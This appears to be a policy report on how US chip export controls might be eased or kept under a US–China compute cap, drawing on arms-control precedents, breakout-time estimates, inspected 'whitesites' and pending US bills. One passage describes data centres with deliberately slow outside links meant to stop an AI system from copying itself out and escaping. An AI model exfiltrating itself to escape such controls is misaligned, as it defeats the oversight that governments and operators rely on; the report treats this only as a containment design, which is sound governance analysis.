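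China has therefore accepted an arms agreement while Western countries restricted its supply of related goods, and it has remained a member even though they have not lifted the restrictions. This is probably the best precedent for a compute cap with the chip controls in place. But the promise to review the chemical controls did not get them lifted, so Chinese negotiators would have good reason to want any relief on chips in writing, with a date.

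The low stakes also weaken the precedent. The controls affect a small part of China's chemical trade, and China has an enormous chemical industry. No country was racing to build better chemical weapons, and the convention required Australia Group members to destroy theirs too, whereas a compute cap might leave the United States with a large stock of chips that it had only promised not to use.

### The sanctions lifted for Iran

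Iran insisted on sanctions relief in the 2015 nuclear deal. According to the sanctions-data company Kharon, the United Nations, the United States and the European Union lifted sanctions in exchange for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. The limits were supposed to lengthen Iran's breakout time, measured here as the time needed to produce enough uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year.

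Even this deal kept controls on trade in nuclear equipment. The sanctions relief mostly covered oil, banking and other ordinary business. Iran agreed to buy sensitive nuclear goods through a supervised procurement channel. A government that wanted to let a company sell such goods to Iran had to submit the sale to a working group of the deal's members and then get the UN Security Council's approval. Iran also had to let international inspectors or the exporting country, depending on the goods, check how it was using them.

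The US could try something similar with China by keeping the chip controls and offering relief from other measures, such as tariffs or the blacklisting of Chinese companies. But it would have less to offer than it had with Iran, because sanctions had cut Iran off from much of the world's banking system and many of its oil customers, while China remains one of the world's largest trading nations.

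The deal's later history is discouraging. President Trump withdrew from it in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was keeping within the main limits. Iran began to exceed those limits about a year later.

In August 2020 Washington tried to bring back the UN sanctions as well, using the deal's snapback clause. The deal's other members rejected the attempt, and the president of the Security Council replied that the American letter had "no legal effect" (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The United States had left the deal and could not persuade the others that it still had the right to enforce it.

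Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the agreement, invoked the clause five years later, on 28 August 2025. The UN sanctions returned a month afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, but nine members of the Security Council voted against it, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). The clause was designed to be veto-proof, CBS News explained, so neither country could block the sanctions.

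By then the clause had limited force. In *United Nations, European Union and United Kingdom Reimposed Sanctions on Iran* (2025), the law firm Debevoise expected the returning European and British sanctions to change little for international business. Israel and the United States had already bombed Iran in June. Iran responded to the sanctions by moving to suspend an agreement with the international nuclear inspectors, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

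China was a party to the Iran nuclear deal throughout, so its diplomats saw firsthand how an American president could withdraw the sanctions relief Iran had received in exchange for limits on its nuclear program. The American relief had lasted little more than two years.

Iran is a poor model for China in other respects. It was much weaker than the countries it was bargaining with, and it had no nuclear weapons. The deal also limited only Iran's nuclear programme, so Iran wanted something in return, whereas a compute cap would limit the United States too.

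### Japan's smaller fleet

Japan faced no embargo when it signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. The treaty let Japan keep three tons of battleships and other capital ships for every five that the United States and Britain could each keep. Japan's naval planners had wanted at least 70% of the American total and doubted that 60% would be enough to win a war in the Pacific.

Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and head of the delegation, accepted the ratio over the protests of other Japanese officers. He saw that a treaty would also make the Americans shrink their fleet, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains. The United States had far more money and shipyards than Japan, so an unlimited race would probably have left Japan with much less than 60%. China would be in a comparable position under the cap of 20 in the earlier example,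 because the cap would narrow an American lead that would otherwise keep growing.

Katō also demanded a freeze on fortifications in the Pacific to make up for the lower ratio, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. In Article XIX (text held by the National Library of New Zealand), the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to leave fortifications and naval bases in specified territories as they were. Hawaii was exempt, but the Americans could not turn the Philippines or Guam into major bases, so a larger American fleet would have had to fight thousands of kilometres from a proper dockyard.

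The freeze addressed the particular danger that worried Japan by making the extra American ships harder to use against it, though it did not give Japan more ships. The equivalent for compute would be a limit on the American reserve or on how quickly the United States could bring it back into use.

American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegation and knew that it would settle for 60% if it had to. Washington could therefore hold out with little risk of losing the treaty. Negotiators over a compute cap could not count on knowing each other's limits so well.

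The treaty held for more than a decade, but the Japanese navy increasingly resented the ratio. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online calls Katō's effort to tie the navy to an international system imperfect. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. At talks on a replacement, it demanded the same upper limit for every country and walked out when the others refused. The treaty lapsed at the end of 1936, which also ended the ban on fortifications.

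The United States, like Japan, disliked having a lower limit. The Interim Agreement of 1972 allowed the Soviet Union more missiles than the United States, to balance American advantages in bombers and overseas bases. Many senators were unhappy, and the Senate insisted on roughly equal limits in future agreements. The Chinese public could resent an unequal limit just as the American public did, even if there were a sound military explanation for it.

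The naval comparison is doubtful for AI. Japan could manage with a smaller fleet because it expected to fight near home, but a country with less compute gets no such advantage from geography. Battleships also took years to build in shipyards that anyone could see, while a rival could put idle chips back to work within weeks.

### What separates the cases

| Agreement | Did restrictions cover the limited item? | Did the restricted country already have enough? | What else did it get? |
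|---|---|---|---|
| SALT and the ABM Treaty | Yes, but Moscow made its own missiles | Yes | American limits and growing exceptions to the embargo |
| NPT | Yes | No, it gave up having any | Nuclear energy under inspection, and its neighbours' restraint |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Partly, through the ingredients | It needed none under a total ban | The same ban for everyone, and a promise to review the controls |
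| Iran deal | Yes, along with much of its economy | No | Relief from most economic sanctions |
| Washington Naval Treaty | No trade restriction | Nearly, for a war close to home | A smaller American fleet and the ban on new bases |

In all four cases involving export restrictions, the suppliers reached an agreement without giving up control of the most sensitive goods. Iran won the most relief but still had to buy nuclear equipment through a supervised channel. These precedents therefore give little support to the idea that Washington would have to abandon every chip control before China would sign. However, they include only negotiations that produced an agreement, so they probably make restricted countries look more accommodating than they are.

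The controls were easiest to accept when the restricted country did not need the restricted goods to reach its limit. The Soviet Union already had its missiles, and a country can comply with a ban on chemical weapons without importing chemicals. China likewise would not need restricted chips to reach the cap of 5 in the earlier example, but under the cap of 20 the United States could stop it from filling its allowance. None of the five agreements put a great power in that position.

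However, the Soviet comparison makes the cap of 5 look better than it is. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited the launchers they owned, but a cap on compute use would leave the United States with a far larger reserve than China. Japan considered a fleet 60% the size of the American one dangerously small, and China is in a much weaker position, with compute equal to about 11% of what American cloud companies own.

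Compensation mattered most when a country lacked that kind of security. Iran wanted economic relief, and Japan wanted American bases kept at a distance. A limit on the American reserve could do for China what the ban on new bases did for Japan, provided Washington could not quickly undo it. A president restored the sanctions on Iran with a signature, but the Americans would have needed years to fortify Guam, and Japan could have watched them do it.

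## Ways to change the controls under a cap, and who could deliver them

Suppliers in the earlier agreements kept their most sensitive restrictions but often offered concessions, such as exceptions or a supervised way to buy. Washington could do the same for China. It would have to decide what to relax and convince Beijing that the relief would last.

| Change to the controls | Effect on China's breakout time | Appeal to Beijing | How easily Washington could reverse it |
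|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on new controls | None at first | Modest | Very easily |
| Relief in phases | Shortens it with each delivery | Depends on what comes first | Later phases only |
| More chips, equipment controls kept | Shortens it soon | Weak, judging by the H200 | Future shipments only |
| More machines, chip controls kept | Shortens it later, but by more | Strong | Hardly at all, apart from servicing |
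| Sales only to inspected data centres | Shortens an open breakout more than a secret one | Better if inspections are mutual | Future shipments only |
| Joint controls on other countries | Closes some routes to hidden chips | A share in the rules, at a diplomatic cost | Easily, by leaving |

### A freeze on new controls

Under a freeze, China's stock of chips would keep growing as it does now. Washington would no longer be free to close new loopholes, something it has often done. CNAS (2025) lists tighter chip controls in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and the rule on remote access followed in November 2026. If the two governments had agreed on a freeze that October, the rule would have broken it.

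The starting date of a freeze would therefore matter a lot. Congress is close to passing further restrictions, so starting this month would suit Beijing better than starting in the new year.

Negotiators would also have to distinguish new rules from additions to existing blacklists. On 23 November the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm under investigation for supplying American AI compute to Chinese customers, along with six other South-East Asian entities, according to Rhodium Group. Beijing might call that a new restriction. But if Washington could add no names, a blacklisted smuggler could register another company. A workable freeze would therefore have to let officials punish breaches of the existing rules.

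A freeze would also preserve the gaps in the equipment controls. For many important machines, Washington bars sales only to certain Chinese chipmakers, so others in China can still buy them. Keeping those sales legal might matter more to Beijing than anything else in the freeze.

### Chips or machines

Washington could let China buy more chips while keeping the equipment controls, or let it buy more equipment while keeping the chip controls. The table below compares these policies with keeping both sets of controls. It starts from the 1.8 million H100-equivalents already in China and assumes that Chinese factories add a million a year under the present rules. In the second row, Nvidia also sells China a million H200s a year. In the third row, new machines raise Chinese output to two million in year two, four million in year three and eight million in year four. These growth rates are invented.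 The times in the table are for a 10^28 FLOP run without preparation.

| | Stock after two years | Breakout time | Stock after four years | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both controls | 3.8 million | 76 days | 5.8 million | 50 days |
| Sell chips | 5.8 million | 50 days | 9.8 million | 30 days |
| Sell machines | 4.8 million | 60 days | 16.8 million | 17 days |

Chip sales would shorten a breakout more than sales of chipmaking machines in the first two years, because factories need time to install and adjust new machines. After four years, the machine sales would have shortened it far more. A short cap would not avoid this problem, since machines sold during it would keep making chips after it ended.

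Selling chips to China also helps only if Beijing wants them. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Beijing largely turned down the H200 and that Nvidia has stopped selling even licensed H200s.

High-bandwidth memory might be a better concession than finished chips or machines. Chinese negotiators reportedly asked for it in 2025, and Huawei is short of it. Every new chip needs its own memory, so if Washington stopped deliveries, Chinese output would fall again once stocks ran out. But the first deliveries could have a large effect, because Huawei may have many unused dies. Washington would have to limit each delivery to what Chinese factories could use within a few months, or China would stockpile memory. Washington would also need South Korea's cooperation, because much of the world's supply comes from there.

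### What a snapback clause could restore

A snapback clause would restore the restrictions, but China would keep the chips it had already received. Suppose China bought a million H200s a year for two years and then expelled the inspectors. It could finish a 10^28 FLOP run in 50 days with those chips, and the restored controls would not slow that run.

The sanctions on Iran gave more leverage because they could cut off its future oil revenue. Restoring a chip control could stop only future chip deliveries, which would hardly matter to a government about to complete a decisive AI system. The clause would be more useful against smaller violations, such as a late declaration or a training run slightly over the limit, after which China would still want the agreement to continue.

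The clause would work best on things China needed continually. A cloud company can cut off rented compute at once. Withholding memory would reduce chip production within months. A chipmaking machine would remain in China, but it needs spare parts and skilled maintenance, so Washington could withdraw permission to service it. The factory could probably keep running for some time with its own parts and engineers, so withdrawing service would limit later production but not stop a breakout that takes weeks.

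Easing the controls in phases would limit how many chips China held if Washington had to invoke the clause. American officials could base the limit on how long they needed to respond. If they needed 90 days to detect a 10^28 FLOP run, confirm it and act, China could hold at most 3.2 million H100-equivalents, or 1.4 million more than it has now. Chinese factories, making a million a year, would add that many in about 17 months even if Nvidia sold nothing. Any import quota would therefore have to shrink as Chinese output grew, and eventually the agreement would have to limit total holdings.

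Scher and colleagues propose a staged version of the MIRI agreement that starts with confidence-building and transparency measures and builds up to the full restrictions. They note that arms control has usually developed this way. In a similar staged deal on export controls, the US might first freeze its controls in return for a declaration of China's chips. It could ease controls on memory once inspectors were working in the largest data centres, and on chipmaking machines only after several years of compliance, if at all.

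Beijing could object that its own early steps are irreversible too. If Washington stopped the process after receiving a list of Chinese chips and data centres, it would keep that information, while China would have received perhaps a few shipments of memory. The United States would presumably hand over a list as well, but it would reveal less because outsiders can already trace most American chips to their owners. China would therefore have good reason to ask for something of lasting value in the first phase.

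### Sales only to inspected data centres

The US already has a programme for selling chips to approved sites. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's CSET, describes the Biden administration's Data Center Validated End-User programme. Operators can apply for approval in advance and then import advanced chips if they follow strict compliance rules.

Such a programme would probably cause resentment if it were applied to China unchanged. A commentary from Fudan University describes this kind of American review as "a largely one-way transparency requirement", because data centres would have to disclose sensitive commercial information, including their purpose. A cap could meet that objection by giving Chinese inspectors the same access to American data centres.

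The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a scenario with such an arrangement on a very large scale. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. The forecasters call this "Plan A" and present it mainly as a recommendation, not a prediction.

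*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a contributor to the project, says the two governments would order chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and both would send auditors to check. They would also find existing chips and move almost all of them to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", which the other side could inspect.

Plan A would keep licensing but make it joint, ending Washington's sole control. Negotiators would still have to decide how many new chips each country's whitesites could receive, and a low Chinese quota could have much the same effect as the present export controls. The plan offers China equality in capabilities rather than chip supply, with both countries raising a common ceiling on AI at the same rate. According to Astral Codex Ten, China would find this attractive because it is losing the race and would benefit from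 an enforced tie.

The forecasters estimate that the governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Based on figures for the end of 2025, the missing 1.5% in China would be about 27,000 H100-equivalents, which would need nearly three years to complete 10^27 FLOP. American cloud companies own 16 million H100-equivalents, and 1.5% of those would be 240,000, enough to do the same computation in four months. So if both governments located the same share of chips, Beijing would have more reason to worry about the missing ones than Washington would.

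That success rate looks optimistic for China, given ChinaTalk's median estimate of 452,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. To get the missing total down to 27,000, inspectors would have to find 94% of the smuggled chips even if they found every other chip in the country. They would probably need something like the amnesty for smuggled chips to get close to that.

Chips sold to inspected sites would still be available for an open breakout, but the design of the sites could slow one. Astral Codex Ten describes data centres with outside connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, which is meant to keep an AI system from escaping. These connections would also prevent a government from training one model across several sites until it installed faster ones. If the agreement also limited the size of each site, China would need extra preparation before it could use all its chips to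 train one model, which could replace some of the delay that the export controls provide. The same rules would slow an American breakout, which the export controls do not.

The AI Futures Project's scenario also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country could destroy the other's AI hardware if the deal collapsed. That would partly solve the problem of chips that nobody can take back, but it would risk starting a war.

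A less violent solution would be to use chips that stop working unless they receive a new authorisation code every few weeks. Washington could then disable chips after delivery. But China investigated Nvidia over suspected kill switches in the H20, and it would be unlikely to accept actual kill switches unless chips in the United States had them too and needed codes from both governments.

The technology for monitoring these sites is not ready, and is expected to take one or two years, according to Astral Codex Ten. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert who surveyed the field in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, thinks a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and checking with inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen.

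Nvidia's tracking software falls far short of what a cap would need. On 30 November the company said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use it, but gave no start date. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That might show that a chip had left Malaysia for Beijing, but not which building it was in. At first, sales to inspected sites would need inspectors stationed there, as Scher and colleagues also assume.

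### Joint controls on everyone else

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, and the coalition would restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment mainly to countries outside the agreement. Among members, the draft emphasizes tracking chips and monitoring their use. It leaves some room for restrictions between members, but if Washington kept its present controls on China, it would be treating a founding member of the council much as the draft treats outsiders.

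Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their agreement. People who value the export controls for protecting that lead will find this hard to accept, while those who value them for delaying a breakout have to decide whether monitoring could serve that purpose instead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a breakout could be quick as long as large numbers of chips exist, whereas rebuilding might take a decade or more if countries dismantled the chips and their supply chain. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they rely on verification and the will to enforce the agreement.

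Both governments would have reason to control supplies to outsiders. Scher and colleagues think a US–China halt without wider enforcement would probably last only a couple of years before the next-closest country caught up. Joint controls would also make it harder to smuggle chips through third countries or rent compute there, so a secret Chinese breakout would take somewhat longer. And they would restrict China's exports as well as America's, because Huawei could no longer sell AI chips to anyone it liked.

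Cai Cuihong's objection to rules defined by Washington alone suggests that a share in writing them would appeal to Beijing. But China would then be helping to run an export control group, after long criticising such groups on behalf of developing countries. Plan A tries to make this easier by offering other countries data centres, access to AI and some of the wealth it creates, although they would have little say in the rules.

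American policy is also moving away from cooperation with China on AI. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* on a leaked State Department letter warning 35 partner countries that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives. To run chip controls jointly with China, Washington would have to explain the change to many of the same countries.

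### What a president could promise

For now, the president can make many of these changes. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president standing authority to control exports for national security and foreign policy reasons. The Commerce Department uses that authority to decide which goods need a licence, where they may go and which applications to approve. The Act exempts these decisions from the usual public consultation and from most court review. The department can tighten or relax a rule without a vote in Congress.

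As the law stood in early December 2026, a president could therefore freeze the controls, license chips for inspected sites or lift most restrictions without new legislation. That president or the next one could also reverse any of these steps. Trump's term ends in January 2029, the year *AI 2040* sets its deal, so any relief he promised could soon depend on his successor.

Chinese officials can look to Washington's reversals over the H20 as well as the Iran precedent. In October 2025, Phenomenal World described the American consensus for putting national security ahead of chip sales as breaking down. Now, about 14 months later, Congress is preparing to write tighter controls into law. Rhodium Group expects policy to remain unsettled because of concern about Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of White House technology advisers. Even if Beijing believed that a president meant to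 lift a restriction, it might well doubt that the restriction would stay lifted.

### The bills before Congress

Congress may soon take some of these choices away from the president. In July lawmakers moved to add three export control measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

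On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed to include them. Congress had not passed the final defense bill by 4 December, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century. The measures will probably become law, though the final text could still change. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure removed.

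The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If it became law this month, a president could not offer those chips before the middle of 2028. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. If this works like congressional review of arms sales, Congress would need enough votes to override a veto, and it has never overridden one to block an arms sale. The review would still delay each licence and open it to public dispute, which would be a problem for an agreement that promises deliveries on a schedule.

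The same bill includes a remote-access provision, backed by Senator Dave McCormick, that targets Chinese companies using advanced chips in overseas data centres. The Commerce Department already restricts this under its November rule. The department could withdraw that rule on its own, but not a statute. Access to rented compute is the concession Washington could most easily reverse, so a rigid ban would deprive negotiators of one of their safest offers.

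The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to write rules for tracking exported AI chips or monitoring stocks of them, according to Faisal. The Act would not prevent a president from offering China more chips, and the tracking could later help inspectors if Beijing accepted it.

The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Negotiators in Congress replaced a complete ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that companies get American permission. That change would help an American negotiator, because Washington could grant permission while China complied with the cap and withdraw it otherwise.

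Democrats and Republicans both support tighter controls, so Congress is unlikely to reverse these measures soon. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats, including Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren, pressed Trump on the controls in September while he was meeting Xi. Warren supports all three bills. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* describes many Republicans moving in the same direction. Democrats won the November midterms and will take control of Congress in January.

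### The Netherlands and Japan

The United States could not ease the controls on the most important chipmaking machines by itself. ASML needs Dutch licences to export its advanced lithography machines, and Tokyo Electron needs Japanese ones for much of its advanced equipment. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) recounts that Biden's staff spent two years preparing the original controls and knew they would have to make allies comply. Washington issued its rules in October 2022. Japan's took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones that September.

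The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes both allies as unwilling participants that still resist parts of the system, including controls based on how a buyer will use the goods. They might therefore welcome a deal that let them sell more. ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China.

Getting allies to restore the controls would be harder. Nearly a year passed between the first American rules and the Dutch ones, and Chinese factories bought heavily in the meantime. The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to align their rules with America's. That is quick for trade diplomacy, but several times as long as many of the breakouts considered here would take.

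An agreement on chipmaking machines would need Dutch and Japanese commitments from the start. Their export licences could expire every few months unless all the supplier countries agreed to renew them. Restrictions would then return by default, and China could not prevent this by persuading one supplier to delay. Beijing would dislike this because any one supplier could end China's relief from the controls without proving a violation.

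Washington could also try to force its allies to comply by claiming authority over foreign machines that contain American technology. The threat might work, but it would be a poor basis for a clause that had to take effect within days.

### Whether a statute would help an American negotiator

A law that limits what a president can offer may strengthen the president's bargaining position. Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found modern bargaining theory, argued that negotiators can gain by limiting their own ability to make concessions. If the other side knows that they cannot concede more, it has no reason to hold out.

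Suppose China would sign a cap in return for relief from export controls worth at least 4 points to it, and the president would be willing to give up to 8. A law that limited relief to 6 would help the president, because China could not hold out for 7 or 8. A law that limited it to 3 would prevent the deal even though both leaders wanted one. In practice, Congress does not know China's minimum, so it cannot tell whether a restriction would improve the terms or make agreement impossible.

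The MATCH Act carries more of this risk than the ban on Blackwell chips, because Beijing probably wants chipmaking machines more than finished chips. But lawmakers have a good reason to restrict the machines, since Washington could not easily take them back once they were sold.

A statute can also outlast its purpose. The Jackson–Vanik amendment, which led Moscow to reject its trade agreement with the United States in 1975, applied to Russia until 2012, more than 20 years after the Soviet Union and its emigration restrictions had ended. Congress could reduce this risk by including a way to lift the controls in the law, for example by suspending certain restrictions for as long as the president certified, on inspectors' evidence, that China was keeping to the cap.

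Such a provision could help more than leaving the president free to decide. China would know in advance what it would get for complying, and Congress would already have consented. A later president would also find the offer harder to withdraw, though not impossible. Congress required the president to certify regularly that Iran was complying with the nuclear deal, but Trump refused to do so in October 2017 and withdrew from the deal seven months later.

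Beijing would most trust relief from the controls that Washington could not reverse. A machine already installed in a Chinese factory would still be there after a US election, but a contract for rented compute might be cancelled. US officials would prefer the contract for that reason. No wording would remove this conflict, but each government could provide something the other continually needed. Washington might supply memory and servicing while China supplied rare earths, and either could stop if the other did.

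The present trade truce already works partly this way, since both governments suspended restrictions they could restore. China would have some protection against an American president who cancelled the relief for domestic political reasons. Neither country would have much protection against a breakout, because a government that expected to win the AI race within weeks could tolerate losing a few months of supplies.
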